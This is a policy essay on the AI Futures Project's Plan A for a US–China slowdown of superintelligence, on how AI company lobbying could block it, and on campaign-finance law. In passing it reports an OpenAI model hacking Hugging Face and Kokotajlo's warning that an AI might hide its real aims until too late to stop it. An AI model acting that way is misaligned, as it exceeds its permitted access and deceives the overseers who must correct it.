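The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, presents Plan A as a year-by-year story in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Superintelligence means AI that is better than the best humans at everything, and also faster and cheaper. The project's *AI 2040*, which announced the plan, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction".

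| Date in the scenario | What happens | What it needs from American politics |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Congress passes an AI Transparency Act and other modest reforms | A majority for disclosure rules |
| 2028 | AI dominates the presidential election | Candidates who compete to offer drastic measures |
| 2029 | The new president pursues a deal with China, and new training stops for a time | A president who chooses a slowdown, and companies that obey |
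| Early 2030s | Training resumes in monitored data centers, under a limit that both countries raise together | Companies that publish their research |
| Mid-2030s | Development pauses at the level of top human experts | Governments that hold the pause for years |
| 2040 | Developers build superintelligence | A deal that has survived the 2032 and 2036 elections |

The two governments don't trust each other, so each must be able to check what the other is doing. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes how in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the governments would tell them to sell only to licensed customers. Investigators would trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centers, which are hard to hide, and the project estimates that they could find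 98.5 percent of the chips. The chips would then go into data centers that both sides' auditors could inspect.

Kokotajlo described two kinds of data center in an August interview with Lawfare. Those that serve customers would stay private, but the connections between their chips would be too slow for efficient training. At those used for research, companies would publish how they train their models and what experiments they run, which he calls "total research transparency". They would still keep their models' weights secret. If the deal broke down, each country could destroy the data centers built under it, so that a new race would not be even faster than the old one.

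### What the plan assumes about company power

The AI 2040 Plan A scenario assumes that the American government does what the AI Futures Project recommends, while other countries behave as the writers think they really would and try to cheat when it suits them. According to the post *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the scenario briefly mentions company opposition, saying "we expect strong opposition to Plan A from the leading AI companies" and predicting that they will find reasons to prefer whatever strategy lets them keep accumulating power. The post notes that the scenario doesn't explore this opposition further because it assumes the United States acts well.

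Kokotajlo does address what companies might do once rules exist. He told Lawfare that a government regulator might lack expertise or be "bought or captured to some extent". If companies had to publish their research, he argued, scientists and rival companies could judge for themselves whether an experiment was safe, and they would notice if a regulator favored one company.

Kokotajlo also worries about the political power companies would gain without a slowdown. A chatbot with 100 million American users could subtly promote its owner's favorite candidate, and a company that controlled an obedient superintelligence might end up controlling the government. He ranks this concentration of power second among the dangers of superintelligence, after losing control of the AI itself. He gives reasons for limiting corporate power and a way to limit it after a deal, but he doesn't explain how a president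 and Congress would overcome that power to get the deal.

Much depends on the assumption that AI will dominate the 2028 election, and the early signs are mixed. In August, Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported that likely Democratic candidates were avoiding Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to pause AI. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, called their caution "a big strategic error" and wondered whether Vice President JD Vance might support a data center moratorium first. Vance has read the AI Futures Project's previous scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). But a candidate could promise to stop data centers without wanting a deal with China over AI research.

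In the scenario, Congress does little of importance before the deal with China. Kokotajlo told Lawfare he may regret this order of events, because China would be more likely to join a system that the United States had already begun to apply to its own companies. 80,000 Hours' interview with him, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, lists some domestic steps. For example, Congress could make companies use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and only 20 percent for research. Acting at home first would start the fight with the companies earlier, since they would face limits before anyone knew whether China would accept the same ones.

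### The authors' odds

Published odds for Plan A differ partly because they cover different outcomes. The newsletter writer Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that individual authors gave it a 3 to 15 percent chance. 80,000 Hours gives 5 to 20 percent for Plan A "or something like it", a broader outcome that is easier to satisfy.

According to Lawfare's interviewer, Kokotajlo raised his probability for Plan A from 15 to 18 percent after an OpenAI model hacked the company Hugging Face in July. He lowered his probability for Plan D, in which companies race ahead with almost no restraint, from 30 to 20 percent. Friedman's range probably predates the change, since its top matches Kokotajlo's earlier figure.

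A deal would also have to last. Friedman cites the project's estimate of a roughly 48 percent chance that it would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Using Kokotajlo's 18 percent chance of adoption, the chance that governments adopt the deal and it still works a decade later is about 9 percent. Using the lowest estimate for adoption, it is below 2 percent. These results are rough, since different people may have made the estimates. Kokotajlo also sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if Plan A happens.

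These odds apply to the real world, where companies lobby, and not to the story, where America makes good choices.

### Where lobbying could act

Companies could prevent Plan A without opposing every slowdown. The president in the scenario also has a Plan C, which would slow American developers by a few months at most so that they stay ahead of China. A company could endorse Plan C as the responsible compromise and appear to support safety while defeating Plan A.

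The argument about China is already familiar in Washington. In his talk *The White House AI Action Plan*, Mark Brakel (2025) of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, accused large AI companies of portraying regulation as surrender to China. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* calls for tighter chip controls so that democracies can secure a commanding lead. Plan A would instead let Chinese companies read American research and catch up. So even the frontier company that has lobbied most for safety rules publicly holds a position that conflicts with the core of the plan.

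Some evidence points the other way. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the US government to build the ability to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Kokotajlo says he was encouraged that OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed the letter. But a company gives up little by endorsing the idea, or by calling for speed limits as OpenAI later did, and would give up a great deal by agreeing to a date.

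Plan A might also divide the industry more than a complete halt would. A developer that had fallen behind could learn from the leaders' published methods. Nvidia could keep selling chips for the many new data centers the plan involves, though governments would decide who could buy the chips. A president who wanted the deal could look for allies among these companies.

If the plan got as far as drafting, companies could loosen its limits considerably by influencing the definitions. The deal treats research differently from serving customers, but the difference isn't always clear. For example, a company's own engineers might count as either customers or researchers when they use its model to write training software. Under an 80/20 rule, that classification could determine how fast the company improves its next model. Negotiators would also have to decide how to measure models' capabilities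 against the limit, and each company would prefer a test on which its own model scored low.

Each country would enforce the rules on its own companies, so American developers would still be lobbying American officials. *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that publishing research would make the rules much easier to choose and enforce. Publication would also make favors to companies harder to hide. Chinese inspectors would see if an American regulator let a company break the limit, and Beijing might then leave the deal. That risk gives a president a reason to resist lobbying, which ordinary domestic laws don't provide. However, outsiders who spot a violation can't punish it themselves.

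Over the following decade, companies could lobby each time the governments considered raising the limit and whenever a new president took office. They might also find allies among voters. In the scenario, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, and most people live on a dividend paid from AI-driven growth. Alexander puts the dividend at $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. These are extreme forecasts, but even a much smaller dividend would give voters a financial interest in how fast AI develops. Some would want to raise the limit, while others might be comfortable enough to leave it alone.

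The government could acquire a similar interest much sooner. In June, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* mentioned reports that senior Trump administration officials had discussed taking equity stakes in major AI companies. Shares might give officials more control, but a slowdown would then cost the government money too.

### Friedman's objection and the replies

Friedman accepts that Plan A is a recommendation, but he objects that the scenario is presented as a test of a policy while it stipulates "the political transformation on which that policy depends". In the story, an alarmed president picks a strategy and soon has companies reorganizing their data centers under foreign inspection. Friedman argues that an election mandate doesn't give a president the administrative apparatus to do this. He says that private companies own the laboratories, Congress controls the money,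 courts hear property claims, states influence construction, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent.

He also thinks the bargain is unstable. China would join to get American algorithms and time to catch up, but those are the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. Monitoring can show whether a country has broken the deal, but it doesn't give the country a reason to stay in after a change of leader or a shift in power. Outside experts can make up for a regulator's lack of knowledge, but not for its lack of legal authority.

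Friedman says little about lobbying, but lobbying strengthens his objection because a company could ask any of the institutions he lists to delay or weaken the plan. He would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and domestic laws that could survive a change of leadership, and treat Plan A as a distant endpoint. Kokotajlo's second thoughts about regulating at home first bring him partway toward Friedman's position.

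The plan's defenders mostly reply that someone has to describe a good outcome before anyone can aim for it. Kokotajlo told Axios that the right policy is worth recommending even to people who will probably ignore it. Alexander wants the plan to serve as a minimum standard, so that voters can ask whether a politician's proposal would lead to a better outcome. He adds that big political changes tend to happen in crises and tend to favor whoever has a plan ready.

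In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answers the general objection that America would never carry out the plan, though he doesn't name Friedman or endorse the plan. He says that if the objection is true, critics should start working on an alternative. He also points out that in January 2020 almost nobody expected Covid to lead to long lockdowns or trillions of dollars in government payments, but many governments had adopted both within months.

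Covid is good evidence that politics can change quickly in an emergency, which weakens any claim that Plan A is impossible. It is weaker evidence that the plan could last, because Covid restrictions became harder to sustain as people tired of them, and Plan A would need support for more than ten years. Voters could also see people dying of Covid, whereas Kokotajlo himself warns that an AI might hide its real aims until it was too late to stop it. There might then be no visible emergency to overcome the companies' opposition.

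### Plans that ask for something different

Other plans need less from government, or need it for a shorter time.

| Plan | What government must do | What leading companies give up | How companies could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety policies | Nothing | Whatever they choose | Change the policy |
| Transparency laws | Pass and enforce disclosure rules | Some secrecy and staff time | Narrow the definitions and lower the fines |
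| Plan C | Impose limits at home for a few months | Part of their lead | Argue that China is too close behind |
| Plan A | Make a deal with China and keep it for a decade | Secret research and most of their lead | Block, weaken or outlast it |
| A full halt | Stop frontier development and police the ban | Their main product's future | Block it, or press for its repeal |

Company safety policies don't need a vote in Congress, but companies can change them whenever they like. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, as The Next Web noted that November. In June, Transformer reported, Anthropic said the world should be able to slow frontier development or temporarily stop it.

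These two positions are compatible, since a company may be willing to stop only if its competitors do. Only governments can make all of them stop, so Anthropic's change moved the decision from a company policy to the laws that all the companies lobby over. The AI Futures Project's *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* expects little from voluntary restraint, arguing that, without intervention, "companies aren't going to choose the safer or more societally beneficial path".

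Transparency laws have a better record, since three states have passed them despite opposition. Congress could also adopt them more easily than any other part of Plan A. But Kokotajlo says that even in his scenario, the 2027 transparency act doesn't change the basic situation, because the companies are still racing. Such a law can't by itself make a company wait, though it may make a stronger law easier to pass, as California's and New York's laws may have done for Illinois's.

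A full halt, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S, would initially need even more political will than Plan A. *AI 185 Preference Cascade* reports that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence outright. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes draft text for a worldwide ban. It concedes that governments won't adopt the agreement "tomorrow" and proposes building up to it in stages.

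A halt would leave lobbyists less to negotiate because it is a simple ban. Officials wouldn't have to decide every year how much more capable a model may become. But companies would have even more reason to fight it, for as long as it lasted. The AI Futures Project thinks that even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within a decade or so, and it would rather use the time to make AI safer. To show how long such deals last, Alexander cites the START nuclear treaties, which survived for about thirty years, and the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two. Nate Soares, who favors a halt, doubts that Plan A would work as written but thinks it could produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop.

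### Why delay could be enough

A company may be able to avoid a slowdown without defeating the rules that would impose it, because AI could advance too far before they take effect. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 reported unanimous agreement among its authors that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slowed down. It gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

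Plan A's schedule would then be too slow. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that going from fully automated AI research to superintelligence might take from a few months to a year, though he is very uncertain. If companies fully automated their research in mid-2027, superintelligence could arrive by mid-2028, before voters had chosen the president who is supposed to prevent it. A deal in time would have to come from President Trump and the Congress that takes office in January.

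Even a willing government would need time to prepare. Alexander says the technology for monitoring data centers would take one to two years to develop. Friedman reports that, by the project's own assessment, much of the core work has not started or is behind schedule. Domestic law is also slow. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in March 2027, most of its measures would not take effect until September 2028 because of its 18-month wait. Companies could gain a few more months by asking for extra hearings or a later start date, as they gained nine months from the rewrite of New York's RAISE Act. On the project's new timeline, those months could decide whether the law took effect in time.

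The timeline may be wrong. Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when he began writing his previous scenario, reached 2030 at the end of 2025, and was back to about 2028 by August 2026. In August he still thought automation would probably not happen by the end of 2027. The November update relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research, which is more direct evidence than a trend in test scores but comes from a single company.

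Sceptics question the scenario's assumptions as well as its date. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the whole scenario implausible because he doesn't think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. The technology writer Ramez Naam expects steep diminishing returns to prevent AI from rapidly improving itself. Lawfare's interviewer cited research by Sayash Kapoor and others that found AI poor at proposing original research ideas. AI has improved quickly since then, so that finding may be out of date.

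A reader of Mowshowitz's post who helps businesses adopt AI makes a different case for slow change, arguing that purchasing rules, legal liability and office habits hold AI back and that greater intelligence won't remove them quickly. This is a good reason to doubt that most jobs will disappear by the mid-2030s. It applies less to AI research, because the frontier companies write their own purchasing rules and are eager to use their own models.

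If the sceptics are right, a year's delay would do much less harm, and Plan A could be a serious mistake. Mowshowitz agrees that Plan A would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050. Companies can therefore argue honestly for waiting, and legislators can't easily tell whether a company believes the argument or merely finds it useful.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggests a way around the disagreement. Both sides would agree now on a list of warning signs, such as unemployment above 25 percent, and promise to be much more open to a slowdown if enough of them appeared. Sceptics could accept this because they expect the signs never to appear. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the promise, since people have largely ignored earlier warning signs.

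A promise to slow down would be harder to break if Congress wrote it into law and the slowdown began automatically when a warning sign appeared. Companies would then have to get Congress to pass a new law to stop the slowdown, whereas now they only have to block one. They could still lobby the official who decides whether a warning sign has appeared, and a sign such as 25 percent unemployment might come far too late for a slowdown to help.

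## Which laws could limit company influence, and would they hold?

American law can make companies reveal more about their political activity, but it can do little to stop them from paying for it. The Supreme Court treats most political spending as protected speech, so judges are most likely to strike down the measures that would block the most money. Governments have more freedom to reduce their dependence on the companies, for example by hiring their own experts.

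Four payments show what each measure would change. Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to the super PAC network Leading the Future, as Bot Mutiny notes. The network's two party arms paid more than $30 million to newly created Delaware companies. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to the nonprofit Public First Action on the condition that it not use the money to influence federal elections.

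### What the Constitution allows

After the Watergate scandal, Congress limited both what people could give to federal candidates and what they could spend on their own to support them. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the limits on contributions because a donor and a candidate could trade money for favors. It struck down the limits on independent spending because someone who buys an ad without consulting the candidate has less to offer in a trade. The Court also held that the government may not restrict some people's speech to give others a relatively greater voice.

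That last point rules out the most common argument for limiting AI money in politics, that a few rich companies drown out everyone else. A legislature has to show that a limit prevents corruption or its appearance, and the Court now defines corruption narrowly, as an exchange of money for official acts.

*Citizens United* (2010) gave corporations the same right as individuals to spend money on elections independently of candidates, though eight of the nine justices also upheld disclosure rules. Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court relied on that ruling to strike down the limit on contributions to groups that only spend independently, which made super PACs possible. The Supreme Court has never reviewed the appeals court's decision.

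The Court moved further in the same direction on June 30, 2026, when it struck down limits on what political parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates. The case was *NRSC v. FEC*, according to *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law. The justices overruled a 2001 precedent that had allowed the limits (Akin Gump, *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination*).

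The ruling left much of the old system in place. Individuals and PACs still face contribution limits, and super PACs still may not coordinate with candidates, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). The ruling would not have affected any of the four payments. But a Court willing to overrule its own precedent to remove a spending limit is unlikely to uphold a new one.

### Lobbying disclosure

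Congress can require lobbyists to name their clients and report their spending. The Supreme Court upheld such requirements in *United States v. Harriss* (1954), reasoning that legislators need to know who is paying to lobby them.

A stricter disclosure law could fill many of the gaps in Meta's reports. Iowa makes lobbyists declare whether they are for or against a bill, and Wisconsin makes lobbyists' clients estimate how they divided their effort among bills. If federal law did both, Meta would have to disclose roughly how much of its $5.9 million went to AI bills and which side it took. Meta could still spend the money, but journalists could check its public statements against its lobbying, which is about as much as better records have achieved in Europe.

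Companies could avoid some of the new requirements by relying on advisers who never contact officials. Congress would need to amend the lobbying law to close that gap. However, either chamber alone could change its rules to require its members to publish their contacts with lobbyists.

### The Delaware companies

Super PACs must report whom they pay as well as who pays them. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) summarizes the group's May 5 FEC complaint against Leading the Future's party arms, Think Big and American Mission.

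Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* says that the super PAC Think Big had reported paying 96.8 percent of its money, more than $6.4 million, to Lantern Production Consultants. Another super PAC, American Mission, had paid 94.4 percent, more than $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies were formed on the same day, a few weeks before the super PACs began spending millions on ads. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports that both companies gave mail centers as their official locations. By late October, the payments had reached $21.3 million to Lantern and $17.4 million to Summit Ridge.

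Companies this new probably didn't provide such a wide range of services themselves. Campaign Legal Center argues that they passed the work to established firms that wanted to keep their role secret, and that federal law requires the super PACs to name those firms. Political consultants usually work for one party, so some may not have wanted to be seen helping a network that backs both. Leading the Future says its methods are legal.

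The super PACs' own donors in the AI case are mostly on record, and the complaint does not allege that the Delaware companies hid donors. The same group did make that allegation in a different case, described in Campaign Legal Center's *CLC Alleges Straw Donor Scheme Funneled Over $2.5 Million to PACs* (2024).

The FEC can't act on the complaint because it has too few commissioners for a quorum. Federal law lets a complainant go to court if the agency does nothing for 120 days. That period ended in early September, but such cases are slow. If the complaint succeeded, voters would learn who made the ads and some consultants might turn down the work, but Leading the Future would have just as much money to spend.

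Nonprofits that spend on elections are harder to regulate, because they often do not have to name their donors. Democrats have repeatedly proposed the DISCLOSE Act since 2010 to require this, and Republicans have blocked it in the Senate. The Supreme Court has also become less willing to uphold such requirements. In 2021 it struck down a California rule that made charities report their largest donors to the state, though that rule covered charities in general rather than election spending. A donor disclosure law would have revealed nothing new about Anthropic's gift, which the company announced. It would have been more useful for identifying the other donors to Public First Action and the donors to Build American AI, the nonprofit on the industry's side.

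### Caps on gifts to super PACs

In November 2024, Maine voters approved a law that directly challenged *SpeechNow*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maine describes the law as barring any person or organization from giving a PAC more than $5,000 a year for independent spending on state and local candidates. Nearly 75 percent voted for it, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Dinner Table Action et al. v. Schneider et al*.

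The law's defenders include Equal Citizens, a group founded by the law professor Lawrence Lessig. They accept *Citizens United* but dispute what the appeals court concluded from it. A donor who promises a senator $1 million for a friendly super PAC in return for a vote is offering a bribe, even if the super PAC never speaks to the senator about its ads. Equal Citizens (2025) argues that the Supreme Court has consistently accepted limits on contributions to prevent such exchanges.

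Magistrate Judge Karen Wolf permanently blocked Maine's law limiting contributions to super PACs in July 2025. She wrote that *Citizens United* "forecloses limits on contribution to independent expenditure groups" (Palanza, 2025, *Federal Judge Blocks Maine's New Limits on Super PAC Contributions*). She also found the law's disclosure requirement unconstitutional, so even disclosure rules don't always survive in court. The appeal is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Dinner Table Action v. Schneider*, and the Chamber has asked the appeals court to rule against Maine.

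If Maine won, two appeals courts would disagree about a question that affects every federal election, and the Supreme Court would be under pressure to settle it. The Maine Policy Institute, a free-market think tank, says this has been Lessig's goal. If the Supreme Court sided with Maine, the federal $5,000 limit on contributions to political committees could apply to super PACs again without a new law, because Congress never repealed it and *SpeechNow* only prevents the FEC from applying it to them.

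Under that limit, the Brockmans could have given Leading the Future about $10,000 a year between them. The Delaware companies would have received very little, since a handful of donors supplied most of the network's money. But *Buckley* would still have protected the Brockmans' right to spend the $25 million on ads themselves. They would have had to do so under their own names, which some rich donors prefer to avoid.

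The best evidence that election rules change policy comes from the states. Before 2010, about half of them banned independent election spending by corporations, and *Citizens United* ended all those bans. In a 2021 study, Martin Gilens, Shawn Patterson and Pavielle Haines compared these states with the others and found that the states that lost their bans then adopted policies friendlier to corporations. Policies that had little effect on corporations did not shift in the same way. Maine's cap is a different kind of rule, but the study suggests that a cap could affect which laws pass if courts allowed it.

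### The ban on gifts by federal contractors

Companies that hold or are negotiating for federal contracts may not contribute to federal candidates, parties or super PACs, or to anyone else for a political purpose. The ban dates from 1940. In 2015, a federal appeals court unanimously upheld the ban on contributions by individual contractors, because officials might otherwise award contracts in return for donations.

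This rule may explain the condition on Anthropic's gift. The company was doing business with the Pentagon at the time, so giving money for federal election ads could have been illegal. Anthropic could also have had other reasons, such as wanting to stay out of partisan races.

A contractor's executives can still give their own money. OpenAI sells to federal agencies, but that doesn't make Greg Brockman a federal contractor. A parent company may also be able to give when a separate subsidiary holds the contract. Penalties have been small. In 2017 the construction company Suffolk paid $34,000 after giving $200,000 to a super PAC.

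Congress could extend the ban to contractors' senior executives. Similar federal rules in finance penalize investment firms if their senior staff donate to officials who help choose managers for public pension funds. Courts have upheld those rules, but the rules mainly cover gifts to officials with power over the contracts. A judge could easily decide that a gift to an independent super PAC is different, which would bring back the problem of *SpeechNow*.

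### Montana's attempt to redefine corporate powers

On November 3, 2026, Montana voters approved Initiative 194 by 65 percent to 34. The initiative, which its supporters call the Montana Plan, tries to get around *Citizens United* instead of challenging it. They argue that a corporation has only the powers state law gives it, so a state can decline to give it the power to spend on elections. Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress, whose paper helped inspire the initiative, says no court ever held that "a state has to give the capacity to spend in politics" (Buchanan, 2026, *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge*).

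The initiative covers businesses, nonprofits and trade associations that operate in Montana. A group that breaks it forfeits its corporate privileges, including limited liability, which protects owners from a company's debts. Few large companies would risk that to run an ad. To regain its privileges, a group must give up whatever it spent and promise to comply, according to Ballotpedia.

But the initiative exempts individuals and political committees, according to the ballot wording reproduced in *Dark money ballot initiative receives Montanans' support* (Bolton, 2026). Even if every state had this law, the Brockmans could have given the same $25 million. Anthropic's gift would also have been legal, because the law covers elections and ballot issues but not policy advocacy. A national version might even hurt Public First more than its rival, Leading the Future, because Public First's largest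 known donor is a company, while much of Leading the Future's money came from individuals.

The legal theory will probably fail. After *Citizens United*, Montana's supreme court upheld a 1912 state ban on corporate election spending, and the US Supreme Court reversed it in 2012 without hearing arguments. *Citizens United* also rejected the idea that a state can make companies give up free speech in return for the advantages of incorporation. Moore could answer that Montana is only declining to grant a power, not taking away a right. No court has decided that exact question, but a judge may see little difference, because the company can't speak either way.

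Opponents sued to overturn the Montana initiative before the Associated Press had called the result. The case, *Frontier Institute v. Knudsen*, went to Judge William Mercer, a Trump appointee (Winger, 2026, *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative*). Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, says his office won't defend the initiative (Ambarian, 2026, *AG Knudsen won't defend Montana political spending in federal court*). Its sponsors have asked to defend it themselves (O'Brien, 2026, *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban*).

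Hawaii's legislature passed a similar law, Act 11, in May 2026. Wing (2026), in *Act 11 lawsuit tracker*, follows two federal suits against it. Fukumoto (2026), in *Will Hawaiʻi AG Defend New Rules On Money In Politics?*, urges state senators to ask the nominee for attorney general where he stands on it. Supporters of these laws therefore have to consider whether their state's attorney general will defend them, as well as how the Supreme Court would rule.

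### Public money for campaigns

Public financing gives candidates an alternative to wealthy donors. New York City, for example, matches small donations from residents at eight to one. *Buckley* allows public financing if participation is voluntary.

However, a public financing system can't give candidates extra money to respond to a super PAC's attack as it happens. Arizona used to give publicly funded candidates more money when opponents or outside groups outspent them, but the Supreme Court struck this down in 2011 as a burden on the right to spend. OPB's *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending* (2026) describes this ruling and several others.

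In 2021 the House passed a bill that would have matched small donations to congressional candidates at six to one, but it died in the Senate. With that match, a $50 donation would give a candidate $350. A candidate facing a campaign as large as the $8.2 million one against Alex Bores would need more than 23,000 such donations to raise the same amount. Public financing might still help a candidate run without the industry's approval. The evidence that it brings in more small donors is stronger than the evidence that it changes which laws pass.

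### Waiting periods for former officials

Former senators must wait two years before lobbying Congress, and former House members must wait one. Senior House aides who worked for a single member only have to avoid lobbying that member's office for a year. So the former deputy chief of staff whom Anthropic hired in early 2026 could lobby every other office in Congress immediately.

Longer and broader waiting periods before lobbying would probably make former officials less valuable to companies, since clients seem to pay mostly for their connections, which fade as their contacts leave office. But Meta could still have spent its $5.9 million on other lobbyists. A former official could also advise a company privately during the waiting period, as long as she didn't contact former colleagues on its behalf.

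Even these rules can fail in court. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against Missouri's two-year wait before former legislators and their staff could lobby, because the state hadn't shown that the wait prevented corruption. Congress would need to pass a law to lengthen the federal waiting periods. A president can make his appointees promise to wait, but the next president can cancel the promise, as Trump did with Biden's ethics rules on his first day back in office.

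### Whistleblowers and government experts

Whistleblower protection helps officials learn what a company would rather not tell them, because an employee who knows that a model failed a safety test could report it without losing her job. California's SB 53 includes such protection, though legislators narrowed it, and it mainly covers employees who work on serious safety risks. In May 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a law that protects people who work on frontier models, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

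Companies can discourage reports in other ways. Until 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after reporters found out. A useful law therefore has to void such agreements as well as forbid companies from firing people who report. It should also cover contractors, who run many of the tests.

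Officials could depend less on companies if they had their own experts. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment until 1995, when it stopped funding the office. It never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen it simply by restoring the funding, and the Constitution doesn't prevent this. The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found in 2014 that state legislatures with fewer resources were more likely to pass model bills written by a business-backed group, which suggests that legislators rely more on outside help when they have little of their own.

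Experts in government still need access to the models, which the companies can refuse unless a law compels them to provide it. The experts also need competitive pay. A specialist who can earn several times as much at OpenAI may leave just as she becomes useful, and then lobby her former colleagues.

### What the measures would do to the four payments

The table assumes that each measure applied nationwide and survived in court.

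| Measure | Meta's lobbying ($5.9 million) | The Brockmans' gift ($25 million) | Delaware payments (over $30 million) | Anthropic's gift ($20 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller lobbying reports | Legal, with bills and positions shown | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Enforced reporting of super PAC vendors | No effect | No effect | Legal, with the real vendors named | No effect |
| $5,000 cap on super PAC gifts | No effect | Stopped almost entirely | Mostly stopped, for lack of money | No effect |
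| Existing ban on contractors' gifts | No effect | No effect | No effect | Legal, but may have kept it out of federal elections |
| Montana's initiative | No effect | No effect | Little effect | Legal for policy work |
| Public financing | No effect | Legal, but perhaps less useful | Legal, but perhaps less useful | No effect |
| Longer waiting periods | Legal, with fewer recent officials to hire | No effect | No effect | No effect |
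| Whistleblower protection | Legal, but perhaps less persuasive | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Government experts | Legal, but perhaps less persuasive | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Only the cap on super PAC gifts would have stopped any of this money, and the Brockmans could have spent theirs another way. None of the measures would have stopped Meta's lobbying or Anthropic's gift. But legal spending can be made less influential. For example, if a Senate committee had its own engineers, they could check a company's claim that a testing rule was unworkable.

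### The case against limits

The First Amendment protects the right "to petition the Government for a redress of grievances", and lobbying is a form of petition. A company facing a law that could close its business has as strong a claim to be heard as anyone. The right also protects lobbying for stricter rules. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that competing railroads did not break antitrust law by campaigning together for laws that hurt trucking companies. Under the same principle, OpenAI and Anthropic could lobby together for a mandatory slowdown, even if a private agreement to slow down would be illegal.

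Laws against corporate political spending also restrict groups that few people think of as corporations. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Challenges Hawaii Law Restricting First Amendment Rights* (2026) objects that Hawaii's Act 11 covers nonprofits as well as businesses. The Chamber represents companies that want to spend, but Honolulu Civil Beat's *Lines Drawn On Citizens United Might Surprise You* (2026) reports legal opposition from both liberals and conservatives. Reason's *Hawaii's end run around ‘Citizens United’ faces a First Amendment roadblock* (2026) says that the law reclassifies corporate political speech as a "power" that the state can revoke. A government might revoke it selectively to punish critics, which is a realistic worry for AI companies after a federal court found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

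Officials would also lose some useful information if they had less contact with industry. That is a good reason not to ban meetings, though hardly anyone proposes a ban. It does little to weaken the case for making officials disclose their meetings, or for capping donations, since a company can explain its technology without giving anyone money.

The most awkward objection for people who want stricter AI rules is that their own side uses the same channels. A $5,000 cap would have blocked nearly all of the $1 million that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave to Public First's super PACs, and probably most of what they spent supporting Bores. It is hard to say whether the safety side would lose more than the industry. The safety side has public opinion in its favor and might do well in elections with less money on both sides. But if both super PAC networks disappeared, the six largest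 companies would keep their 324 lobbyists, while safety groups would lose their main way to reward a legislator who defied those companies.

Campaign Legal Center wants to go further and overturn the rulings that allow unlimited spending. It argues that these rulings undercut the First Amendment because they let a tiny, wealthy group drown out everyone else. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in *Buckley*, so the change would require the Court to reverse itself or a constitutional amendment. An amendment normally needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers of Congress and approval by 38 states.

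### Taking the companies to court

When lobbying blocks a law, its supporters can go to court instead. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI and two other nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, asking a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models. They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful and unfair business practices and lets courts order companies to stop them. The plaintiffs want to stop practices that include developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

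The plaintiffs use the companies' own warnings against them. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" and Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company would find it hard to argue in court that these dangers are imaginary after describing them to legislators for years.

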